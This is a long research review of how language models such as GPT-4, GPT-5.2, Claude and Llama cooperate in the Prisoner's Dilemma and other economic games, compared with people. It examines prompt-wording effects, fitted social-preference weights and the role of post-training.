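Repetition doesn't explain the disagreement well. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a gap only when the game was repeated, so the repeated games with GPT-5.2 should have shown one too. The games in Barreda-Tarrazona's study had a known end, which makes it profitable to exploit a cooperative partner in the last round, but this doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. The games run by Blonski and colleagues had a random end, like those with GPT-5.2, and people still cooperated less with the machines.

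The kind of machine could matter more. Neither of those two experiments used a language model, and people may expect something different from a chatbot than from a program that imitates choices or maximises profit. People also became much more familiar with chatbots after 2022. But without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 only 49% of the time, which suggests that playing against a language model isn't enough to make people cooperate readily.

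That leaves chat, which made by far the largest difference in the experiment with GPT-5.2. But chat helps people cooperate with each other as well. In Dvorak and Fehrler's noisier game, a conversation before play raised cooperation between people from 26% to 79%. For chat to remove a machine penalty, it has to help more with a machine than with a person, and one of the four numbers needed to check this is missing:

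| Partner | No chat | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 85% |
| Person | Not tested | 76% |

If people without chat would have cooperated with each other 60% of the time, the machine penalty was 11 points and chat removed it, but if they would have cooperated 45% of the time, there was no penalty. Anwar and Georgalos consider the 49% consistent with a machine penalty because people often defected against a chatbot that opened with cooperation, but people often defect against cooperative people too. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, the group with the most similar incentives (δ = 0.75 and R = 40) cooperated in 61% of first rounds, compared with 58% for people facing GPT-5.2 without chat. Those students had played many more supergames, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a large penalty.

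Other experiments suggest that talking to a machine increases cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues, in which ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and a program, raising it to the level found between people. They also cite Niszczota and colleagues, who found that communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), which first appeared online a few months before ChatGPT, about 60% to 80% of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was a human or an AI.

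However, communication before play does not always make people cooperate as much with chatbots as with other people. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people could communicate with their partners before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers gave the AI agents one of three characters: a selfish one, a cooperative one that aimed to help its human partner, and a fair one that balanced its own interest against the common interest while slightly favouring its own. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did.

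GPT-5.2 was closer to the fair agents. It offered to cooperate, warned that it would retaliate, and usually did what it said. This may be why people did not take advantage of it after talking to it. Anwar and Georgalos offer a similar explanation for why one conversation was enough. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, chat before every round raised cooperation between people by a further 11 points, probably because it let them repair an agreement after a defection. There is less need for such repairs with a partner that rarely defects first.

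## Does the result hold when the wording, the game or the model version changes?

The result often doesn't hold. Three open models cooperated in every round when researchers named the moves Cooperate and Defect, but in only 36% to 52% of rounds when the names were Circle and Square. GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself 98% of the time when its role description was in ordinary sentences, but 23% of the time when nearly the same description was a bulleted list. Other models still cooperated in the first round when the moves had neutral names. A cooperation rate therefore describes one model with one prompt, and researchers need several more tests to find out how much of it is due to the model rather than the prompt.

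### The story around the payoffs

A player who considered only the payoffs would make the same choice with a friend as with a business rival. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by varying the story and the payoffs separately. They combined four games with five stories and ran each combination 300 times per model. The stories were a summit between two heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends.

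The examples in the paper fit the same four numbers in every game, in a different order:

| Game | T | R | P | S | Best choice for a self-interested player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Do the opposite of the partner |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | Do the same as the partner |
| Prisoner's Delight | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Cooperate |

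Prisoner's Delight is a useful check because cooperating has a higher payoff whatever the partner does. GPT-4 always cooperated in it. GPT-3.5 tended to defect even there, so its defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma are not evidence that it was responding to the incentives.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 mostly defected, but it always cooperated when the story was about friends. Lorè and Heydari estimated how much each game and each story helped predict a model's choices. For GPT-4, the average game mattered about three times as much as the average story. For Llama 2, the two mattered almost equally. For GPT-3.5, the story mattered more, though neither predicted that model's choices well.

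The stories seem to have changed the players' goals as well as the setting. When GPT-4 explained why it cooperated with a friend, it described benefiting the friendship as the ultimate goal, whereas the chief executives' goal was to make a profit. So a model that cooperates for the sake of a friendship may just be following its instructions.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in standard terms, in moral terms (the moves were to "cooperate fairly" or "exploit" the other person) and in terms of risk. All three versions told the model to maximise its points. Two copies of each model played 30 matches per version. The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 19 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 9 each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's difference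 was not statistically significant. The risk version was misleading because it described cooperation as the safer move, although only a player who cooperates can score nothing in a round.

People also respond to the story around a game, so this sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish chatbots from people. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people chose differently depending on whether the experimenters presented the game as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. Taking such a name into account may be sensible, because it can suggest how other players will behave.

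### The names and order of the moves

"Cooperate" sounds more favorable than "defect", so a fair test needs neutral names for the two moves. It should also vary which name stands for cooperation and which is listed first.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the prompt step by step. Two copies of an open model played each other for 50 rounds, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in the original version. The first prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The table shows how often the first of the two copies cooperated.

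| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves had their usual names. Renaming the moves cut their cooperation roughly in half or more. The exact rates in the last row are uncertain, because each comes from only three to five runs that varied widely, but the drop is large for all three models.

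The researchers then generated 48 random games with neutral names, six of which were social dilemmas. The three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time in those six. Qwen2.5 72B, which had always cooperated in the named game, cooperated no more than 1% of the time in any of them.

Suggestive names for the moves can't explain the best-known chatbot results. Mei and colleagues called the moves "push" and "pull", and Xie and colleagues reused their prompts, yet most of the leading models still cooperated in more than 90% of first moves. Suggestive names explain much of the behavior of the models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated without such names.

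Neutral names for the options can also distort results if a model prefers one of them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), option A always means cooperation and always comes first. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), a set of experiments that varied the prompt's language and the model's assigned personality, option A means defection. A model that favors the letter A would therefore appear more cooperative in the first paper than in the second. The first paper did not swap the labels or their order and describes this as an unresolved question.

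*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a better control. For every match, a program drew one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, to name the options, and separately varied their order. Cooperation rates for the 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99% to 100% of first rounds, so some models cooperate from the start even when the options have neutral names.

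### Goals and assigned characters

An instruction to maximise points implies defection in a one-shot game, where defecting always earns more. In a repeated game, it does not determine which move is best, because two copies that keep cooperating may earn three points a round, compared with one for two that keep defecting. The cleanest test of the instruction's effect would remove it and change nothing else. Akata and colleagues instead added an explicit goal to GPT-4's prompt, and the model remained just as unforgiving.

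Ye and colleagues found that a model told to maximise its payoff can cooperate at very different rates depending on how the instruction is presented. They asked each model to play a character who wants to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play and stays competitive. They described this character in two sentences of prose, a bulleted list or a small table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose and 23.0% with the list.

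The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced when two copies of a model played each other.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the record of past rounds | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

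For the first three models, the layout of a few lines about their character mattered far more than whether the game was about fairness or risk. A bulleted list seems unlikely to affect people this much, and unlike the name "Wall Street", it gives no hint of what the partner will do.

Part of the effect comes from pairing a model with itself. When both players are copies, one extra defection can provoke another, and the cooperation rate counts both. Against four scripted opponents, the change from prose to a list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. The effect was also larger in matches between copies for Claude and Gemini, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek.

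Two details of the experiment also make the comparison between formats less reliable. The wording was not identical, since "while staying competitive" became a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive" in the list. And when the software could not read an answer after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would have lowered the measured cooperation rate.

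Giving a model a different character also changes its play, as Guo found when asking models to act as fair or selfish players. Mei and colleagues found that chatbots changed their choices in economic games when asked to act as a mathematician or a legislator. The chatbots became more generous when they had to explain themselves or were told that a third party would observe their choices.

Many comparisons with people tell the chatbot to play a character, such as a student in Los Angeles or Japan, without testing how the character affects its choices. A proper control would include a version with no character and more than one wording of each character.

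### Language and temperature

Translating a prompt can change its tone, so an experimenter should check that the payoffs and move names still match in every version. *FAIRGAME* found that the language affected how consistent models looked. For one combination of assigned personalities, when the players knew each other's personality, every model's results were tightly clustered in English but more spread out in French.

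*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses the same prompts, which present the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties instead of rewards. Each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. This story gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, so a model could recognise the game in any language it knows well. A second story, translated into the same languages, would help separate the effect of language from the effect of recognising the game.

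Fontana and colleagues found that changing the temperature had little effect on Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found no effect on the three larger models when the game had its usual name. These models cooperated in every round, both at a temperature of 0.7 and when the software always picked the most likely word.

When the choices were labelled Circle and Square, cooperation depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0, where the model always picks the likeliest word, to 0.7 cut Qwen2.5 72B's cooperation rate from 100% to 47% but raised Qwen2.5 32B's from 8% to 36%. In one of the random dilemmas, Qwen2.5 72B's rate fell from 98% to 1%.

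In a repeated game, each move becomes part of the next prompt, so one different move early on can change the whole match. If the model always picks the most likely word, as it does at temperature zero, even a slight preference can produce the same move fifty times in a row and look like a firm disposition. A preference that appears at several temperatures is better evidence of a firm disposition.

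### Recognising a famous game

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recall what people write about it instead of responding to the payoffs. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that models reproduce the textbook solutions of well-known games, which people can only approximate. The textbook solution to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, so recalling it can't explain Brookins and DeBacker's finding, included in Teo's survey of the evidence, that GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people. But recall could also favour cooperation, because writing about repeated games often recommends tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation.

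Llama 3 8B may have defected because it recalled the game. It cooperated 2% to 3% of the time when the prompt named the game, 51% when it did not, and 100% when the payoffs were also unfamiliar. The prompts without the name also presented the game as a neutral task, so the name may not be the only cause of the difference.

GPT-4 sometimes misidentified other games as the Prisoner's Dilemma. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain its choice in a Stag Hunt, it stated the payoffs correctly but called the game a classic example of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It still cooperated, and the reason it gave was the hope that the other player would also see the benefit.

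Leaving out the name is a weak control, since the payoffs and rules may be enough to identify the game. Gao and Raffo never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma or a prison, but they had no named version for comparison. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a fuller set of controls:

- the game in its usual form;
- the same payoffs with a new story and new move names;
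- a new story with different numbers;
- changed payoffs that make cooperation the better move whatever the partner does.

The design also includes a version that names the game, and a separate question in which the model must identify the game from the instructions. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) put a similar question about a coordination game to 14 models, ten times each. A correct answer shows that a model can recognise the game, but not that it makes a particular move because of this.

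The version with changed payoffs, which make cooperation the better choice, helps show why a model defects. A model that responds to payoffs would switch to cooperation, while one that has learned to defect in anything resembling a Prisoner's Dilemma would keep defecting. But a model that cooperates regardless of the payoffs would also pass this test, and many chatbots from 2023 and 2024 may do that. Testing them would require a game in which mutual cooperation is worse than mutual defection.

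Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments were reasoning. They point out that a model can't easily succeed by relying on memory against unfamiliar opponents that sometimes act at random, and that the models' explanations changed to reflect patterns in an opponent's play. This is good evidence against a memorised series of moves but weaker evidence against a memorised rule, because a model that had only learned tit-for-tat from its training text would also adapt to its opponent.

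### From one game to another

Xie and colleagues found that three of the five leading models from 2024 always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but most of the five tended to contribute only half of their money in a public goods game. A model that cooperates to improve the joint outcome should be generous in both games.

In that game, four players each have $20 and decide how much to put into a common pot. Each player then receives half of the pot, so contributing a dollar costs the giver 50 cents and earns the other three players $1.50 between them. A player who wanted the highest total for the group would have contributed everything. The other players gain $3 for every dollar the giver gives up, compared with $1.33 in the Prisoner's Dilemma that the same models played, where cooperating cost $300 and earned the partner $400.

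The models may have given half because it seemed fair. Half is an obvious compromise, and most models also split the money evenly in the dictator game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no middle option, so a model with the same leaning has to choose between full cooperation and none. Half is still more than most groups of people give. Affonso cites an average of about 38% of the money in public goods experiments.

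Xie and colleagues tried to measure this kind of inconsistency. They assumed that a player maximises a mix of its own payoff and its partner's, with a weight b on its own. At b = 1 the player is selfish, and at b = 0.5 it maximises the joint total. For each game and each value of b, they calculated how far the player's choices fell short of the best choices for that mix, against a partner who plays like a randomly chosen person. Plotting this shortfall against b gives one curve per game. The inconsistency score is the average gap between the curves of different games, so a lower score suggests that the player weighs the two payoffs similarly in each game.

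The researchers did this twice, once with a linear version that adds up the weighted payoffs and once with a curved version that gives less credit for very unequal payoffs.

| Player | Inconsistency, linear | Inconsistency, curved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| People | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.118 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.125 | 0.125 |
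| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.143 | 0.133 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least consistent by the first measure and Gemini 1.5 Pro by the second. Gemini often split the money evenly in the dictator game, but it often offered $90 or more out of $100 in an ultimatum game, where the partner can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing.

The differences are small, and Xie and colleagues give no margins of error for them. Even a player with one fixed motive might not score zero, because the same motive can produce differently shaped curves in different games. The human score also describes a whole population, whose averages could stay similar from game to game even if individual people were very inconsistent. Claude's score of 0.143, against 0.114 for humans, therefore doesn't show that Claude was less consistent than a typical person.

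### From one version to the next

The differences between model versions are larger than the wording of the human comparison could explain. The table shows rates from Affonso for models that all played the same set of partners. The rates cover whole matches, not just first moves.

| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 39% | GPT-5 Mini: 6% |
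| OpenAI Nano | | GPT-4.1 Nano: 15% | GPT-5 Nano: 2% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8% | Gemini 2.5: 29% | Gemini 3: 57% |

Cooperation fell from one generation to the next in OpenAI's small models and rose in Google's. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini could not have assumed that the new model would behave similarly. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so the decline does not extend to all of OpenAI's later models.

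The larger models played only scripted opponents, usually with one match per condition, so their rates are less certain and not directly comparable with those in the table. The gap between the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 40%) and the larger Claude models (69% to 72%) may partly reflect this difference in opponents. But differences between models are not entirely due to their opponents, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time right after a partner had cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano did so only 2% of the time.

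Newer models also differ in how they treat a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than half the time in every round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth. According to Affonso, people usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, which is more than Gemini but far less than Claude. The model figures combine results from the Prisoner's Dilemma and other cooperation games.

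Model size within a family also affects play. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B played more cautiously than the 70B version in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that smaller Llama and Claude models gave more varied answers than larger ones. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos named the game, the same two Llama models cooperated 2% and 100% of the time. With the name removed and the payoffs rescaled, both always cooperated, so testing only one of these prompts would have led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of size.

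### Does play predict other behaviour?

A model's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly predicts its play in other games. In Affonso's data, models that cooperated more also tended to trust more. On an index of trust, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. But more cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining over a sum of money. In matches between models, demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the sum, regardless of how often the model cooperated.

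A personality questionnaire poorly predicted how often chatbots would cooperate compared with people. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32% of people, and GPT-3.5 than 17%, yet both cooperated far more often than people did. GPT-4 did cooperate more often than GPT-3.5, as their scores would suggest.

The evidence for people is also mixed. Mei and colleagues note that personality traits help predict various kinds of behaviour, but they distinguish agreeableness from a tendency to cooperate. Dreber and colleagues found that generosity in a dictator game was linked to cooperation only where cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

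All of these comparisons are between games, or between a game and a questionnaire. They don't show whether a model that cooperates in games would also cooperate as a negotiator or purchasing agent. Affonso says nobody has yet tested whether the differences between models carry over to negotiations in ordinary language.

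## Why do chatbots cooperate more than people?

Researchers have not settled this question. Chatbots often choose as if the partner's payoff counted about as much as their own, but this describes their choices without explaining them, and the best-known estimate of that weight is less well supported than it appears. Evidence from one-shot games and the last rounds of repeated games makes it unlikely that chatbots cooperate only because they expect cooperation in return. Some of the tendency to cooperate seems to come from the text that models learn from. Post-training lowered cooperation in the largest comparison of models before and after it, which counts against the obvious guess that post-training is the cause.

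### The weight on one's own payoff

Mei and colleagues looked for the goal that best predicts each player's choices. They assumed that a player maximises

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where b is the own-payoff weight. They tried eleven values of b, from 0 (selfless) through 0.5 (highest joint total) to 1 (selfish), and scored each choice by its value against a randomly drawn person:

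error = (1 − value of the choice / value of the best choice)²

The error averaged over all the games was lowest at b = 0.5 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and at b = 0.6 for people. Xie and colleagues later found 0.5 for all five of the leading chatbots they tested.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a difference that small can reverse a player's choice. The payoffs T = $700, R = $400, P = $300 and S = $0, which fit the published average earnings, also reproduce every error that the paper prints for this game. With these payoffs, the two moves are worth:

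| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 400 | 700b | b < 4/7 |
| Partner defects | 700(1 − b) | 300 | b < 4/7 |

The threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, in both rows because cooperating always costs the player $300 and gives the partner $400. A player with b = 0.5 therefore always cooperates, and a player with b = 0.6 always defects. The fitted values for chatbots and people fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which seems to explain the gap in cooperation.

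### Why the fitted weights prove little

The values b = 0.5 and b = 0.6 are one step apart on the grid and give nearly equal errors. For people, the average error is 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. For each of the two chatbots, the two errors are the same to two decimal places.

A deeper problem with the method is that any behavior fits b = 4/7, because cooperating and defecting are then worth the same and no choice counts as an error. On a fine enough grid of b values, 4/7 would fit the Prisoner's Dilemma perfectly for GPT-4, for people and for choices made by coin toss. On the actual grid, 0.6 fits GPT-3.5 slightly better than 0.5 in this game (an error of 0.0024 against 0.0042), even though a player with b = 0.6 should always defect and GPT-3.5 cooperated in 77% of sessions.

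Other games have the same problem at b = 0.5. In the dictator game, every way of dividing the money gives the same total, so every choice is equally good for a player who cares only about the total. The same is true of the public goods game and of the second player in the trust game. In all three, the reported error at 0.5 is zero for people and for both chatbots. A best fit near 0.5 therefore depends on the choice of games as well as on how the players behave.

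People's slightly higher weight comes mostly from the ultimatum game, where a partner can reject an offer. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the error for people's offers from 0.18 to 0.14, the largest improvement in any game. People's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma contributes much less to the higher weight.

The errors at the two ends of the scale are more informative:

| | Error if the goal is the partner's payoff (b = 0) | Error if the goal is one's own payoff (b = 1) |
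|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.34 | 0.17 |

People's choices were much closer to selfish play than to selfless play, while GPT-4's were about equally far from both. This is decent evidence that the chatbots were more generous than people across these games, but it doesn't show exactly how much weight either gave to the other player's payoff.

Mei and colleagues also estimated b by a second method, which assumes that players choose a move more often the more it is worth to them. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they got 0.568 for GPT-4, 0.570 for GPT-3.5 and 0.572 for people. The chatbots' weights are significantly lower than people's, but only the order of the three is meaningful, because the size of the differences depends on the units of the payoffs. In this method, the logarithm of the odds of cooperating equals the difference in value between the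 two moves, which is 400 − 700b when payoffs are in dollars. GPT-4's odds were 11 to 1, which gives b = 0.568, and even a player who cooperated 99% of the time would get 0.565. With payoffs in hundreds of dollars, the same method would give 0.23 for GPT-4, 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.60 for people.

### Generosity or expected reciprocity?

A selfish player may also open with cooperation in a five-round game. Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. A player who cooperates for four rounds and defects in the fifth earns $2,300 against grim trigger. If the partner turns out to be a defector, the player can switch after round one and earn $1,200. Defecting from the start earns $1,900 against grim trigger and $1,500 against a defector. Opening with cooperation is therefore the better plan if the chance of grim trigger is above 3/7, or 43%. (If the cooperative partner plays tit-for-tat,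 the chance has to be above 75%, because a player can defect once and then make peace.)

GPT-4's high first-move cooperation rate is as consistent with this kind of calculation as with generosity. To separate the two, researchers need to study choices that can't bring a later reward, or find out what the player expects the partner to do.

One-shot games offer no later reward for cooperating, and their results are mixed. GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the game Brookins and DeBacker used, but GPT-4 nearly always defected, as a selfish player would, in the Japanese game Polachek and colleagues used.

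Cooperating in the last round of a repeated game can't bring a later reward, yet GPT-4 and two Claude Opus models often did it. Gemini 3 Pro never did, so its play looks much more like that of a player who plans ahead only for its own score.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test of last rounds on seven families of small open models. Each model saw a scripted record of past rounds and made one more decision. One version of the prompt said that this was the final round. The other gave a 99% chance of another round, said that later rounds would reveal the player's action, and set the goal of earning the most points in the long run. In one of the games, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a player can give up points to benefit the other two, the models cooperated 64% of the time when the game might continue and 61% in the final round, where a player who cooperated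 only for later rewards would never cooperate.

The instruction changed the models' play in other games, so they had not simply ignored it. When they shared a limited resource, they held back 15 percentage points more often if the game might continue.

A selfish player should also cooperate less with strangers than with a lasting partner, but the five small models that Gao and Raffo tested did not cooperate much less with strangers. This is weaker evidence, because the models may have favoured the first option listed.

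### Choices and stated beliefs

*Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test of the two readings. It uses a one-shot game in which the second player sees whether the first has cooperated or defected before choosing. Two cooperators get 30 points each, and two defectors get 10 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5.

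The second player already knows the first player's move, and there are no later rounds. If the second player cooperates, it must be for some reason other than hoping to earn more points.

The researchers put the whole game into one prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had to give a first move, a reply to cooperation, a reply to defection, and two estimates of how likely a human partner was to cooperate. The prompt included no goal or promise of a reward. Each model answered the prompt 200 times at the default temperature of 1. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Miettinen and colleagues that used the same game and questions.

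| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 24% | 88% | 57% |
| Cooperates after the partner cooperated | 65% | 93% | 47% |
| Cooperates after the partner defected | 69.5% | 68.5% | 16% |
| Estimated chance that the partner answers cooperation with cooperation | 59% | 65% | 49% |
| Estimated chance that the partner answers defection with cooperation | 69% | 59% | 20% |

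GPT-4 almost always gave up 20 points to repay a partner who had cooperated and usually gave up 5 points to help one who had defected, while a selfish player would have kept the points in both cases.

Its opening moves don't fit selfish play either. With these payoffs, a selfish first player should cooperate only if

chance of cooperation after cooperating ≥ 0.2 + 1.6 × chance of cooperation after defecting.

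GPT-4 estimated, on average, a 59% chance that people would cooperate after a defection. For a selfish player to gain by cooperating, the chance that people would cooperate in return would then have to be 114%, which is impossible. GPT-4's estimates for the two moves were both too high and differed by only 6 or 7 points, while people actually cooperated 47% of the time after cooperation and 16% after defection. Because GPT-4's estimates differed so little, a selfish player who relied on them would defect.

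GPT-3.5's answers are harder to interpret. It estimated that people would cooperate more often after a defection than after cooperation. In 34% of its answers, it followed the same pattern, cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator. Its opening moves were not significantly related to its estimates. By contrast, when GPT-4's estimate of the chance that its partner would repay cooperation was 10 points higher, its cooperation rate was 9 points higher. For people, the same difference in estimates went with a 5-point higher cooperation rate.

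These beliefs are only text that the models wrote. Each model gave all its choices and estimates in one answer, so it may have written estimates that fit the moves it had just named.

### Conditional welfare

A single fixed weight, b, on a player's own payoff can't explain why some players cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. In this game, a player with a fixed weight cooperates with a cooperator if b is below 5/9 and with a defector if b is below 8/9, so anyone who cooperates with a cooperator should also cooperate with a defector. Yet 38% of people cooperated only with cooperators, as did GPT-4 in 29% of its answers.

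Bauer and colleagues used a model by Charness and Rabin that has two weights on the partner's payoff. One, ρ (rho), applies when the player is ahead of the partner, and a smaller or equal one, σ (sigma), applies when the player is behind. The model calls for four kinds of second player:

| Second player | ρ | σ | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | at least 4/9 | at least 1/9 | 35.5% | 64% | 9% |
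| Copies the first player | at least 4/9 | below 1/9 | 29.5% | 29% | 38% |
| Does the opposite | below 4/9 | at least 1/9 | 34% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Always defects | below 4/9 | below 1/9 | 1% | 2.5% | 47% |

The researchers then checked whether each player's first move was the best one, given the player's stated beliefs and the weights implied by the replies. The first move was the best one in 97% of GPT-4's answers, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79.2% of people's. Pure self-interest explained 2.5% of GPT-4's answers, 0.5% of GPT-3.5's and 26% of people's. Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT "hyper-rationally" pursues social welfare while looking after itself.

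The 97% figure is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because the researchers chose the weights that best fitted each combination of first move and replies. If a player opens with cooperation and answers cooperation with cooperation, some permitted pair of weights makes the opening move correct whatever the player believes. More than four in five of GPT-4's answers fitted this pattern. Players who open with defection provide the main test of the model, and it explained 18 of GPT-4's 24 answers of that kind.

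Randomly generated answers also fitted the model 72.5% of the time. Bauer and colleagues report that all three groups did significantly better. This holds for the two chatbots but not for people, whose figure was 76 out of 96. A standard test comparing that with 145 out of 200 random answers gives a p-value of about 0.2. These results therefore give little basis for calling GPT-4 more rational than people. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 acted as if it cared about the partner's payoff, even when it was behind.

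A later version of the paper, *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, reports that GPT-4 Turbo also cooperates more than people do and overestimates how much they cooperate. But finding a goal that fits a model's choices doesn't explain how the model came to have that goal.

### Learned from text, or trained in afterwards?

A chatbot could have picked up the tendency to cooperate in two stages of training. It first learns to predict human writing, and Bauer and colleagues think GPT probably absorbed people's concern for fairness and efficiency from human input in training. Post-training then teaches it to give answers that people rate highly. A model rewarded for helping users might also help a partner in a game, although Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained its models to behave in a particular way in these games.

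Comparing a chatbot with its base model, the version before post-training, could help distinguish between the two explanations. If post-training creates the tendency to cooperate, the base model should cooperate less.

In Llama 3 8B, however, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that post-training restrained an existing tendency to cooperate. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier layers to show what it would answer if processing stopped there. In the base model, the weight on cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13 of 32, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stayed high to the end. The post-trained version also leaned towards cooperation, but turned towards defection in its last layer.

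That result comes from one small model, which behaved unusually. The larger Llama 3 70B is also post-trained, but it cooperated in every round when the prompt named the game. The lens also can't distinguish a preference for cooperating from a preference for the word "cooperate", which may be common in writing about this game.

Comparing finished models is less useful for explaining why they cooperate. According to *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on unusual model behaviour, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round of ten matches each, as Claude Sonnet did, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 71% of the time. The paper concludes that the tendency to cooperate isn't purely a product of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses people's ratings. But the models differ in so many ways that these results barely support that conclusion, and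 the paper calls for comparisons of the same model before and after post-training.

Liu and colleagues compared three versions of each of their seven model families: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds, and the prompt included up to the last 40 rounds. The table shows average cooperation in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The columns give the total benefit to the other two players for each point the giver gives up.

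| | 2.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| After training on examples | 16% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| After further training on preferences or rewards | 12% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Post-training lowered cooperation by about 40 percentage points, and the training on examples caused nearly all of that drop. Base models also cooperated more on average than post-trained models in the five other games with two possible moves.

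Base models in this table cooperated close to half the time regardless of the payoffs, so they may have been choosing almost at random rather than being nicer. Random choice could explain much of this result, but it can't fully explain how base models behave, because they made the cooperative choice about 87% of the time in a game where players had to join a common project.

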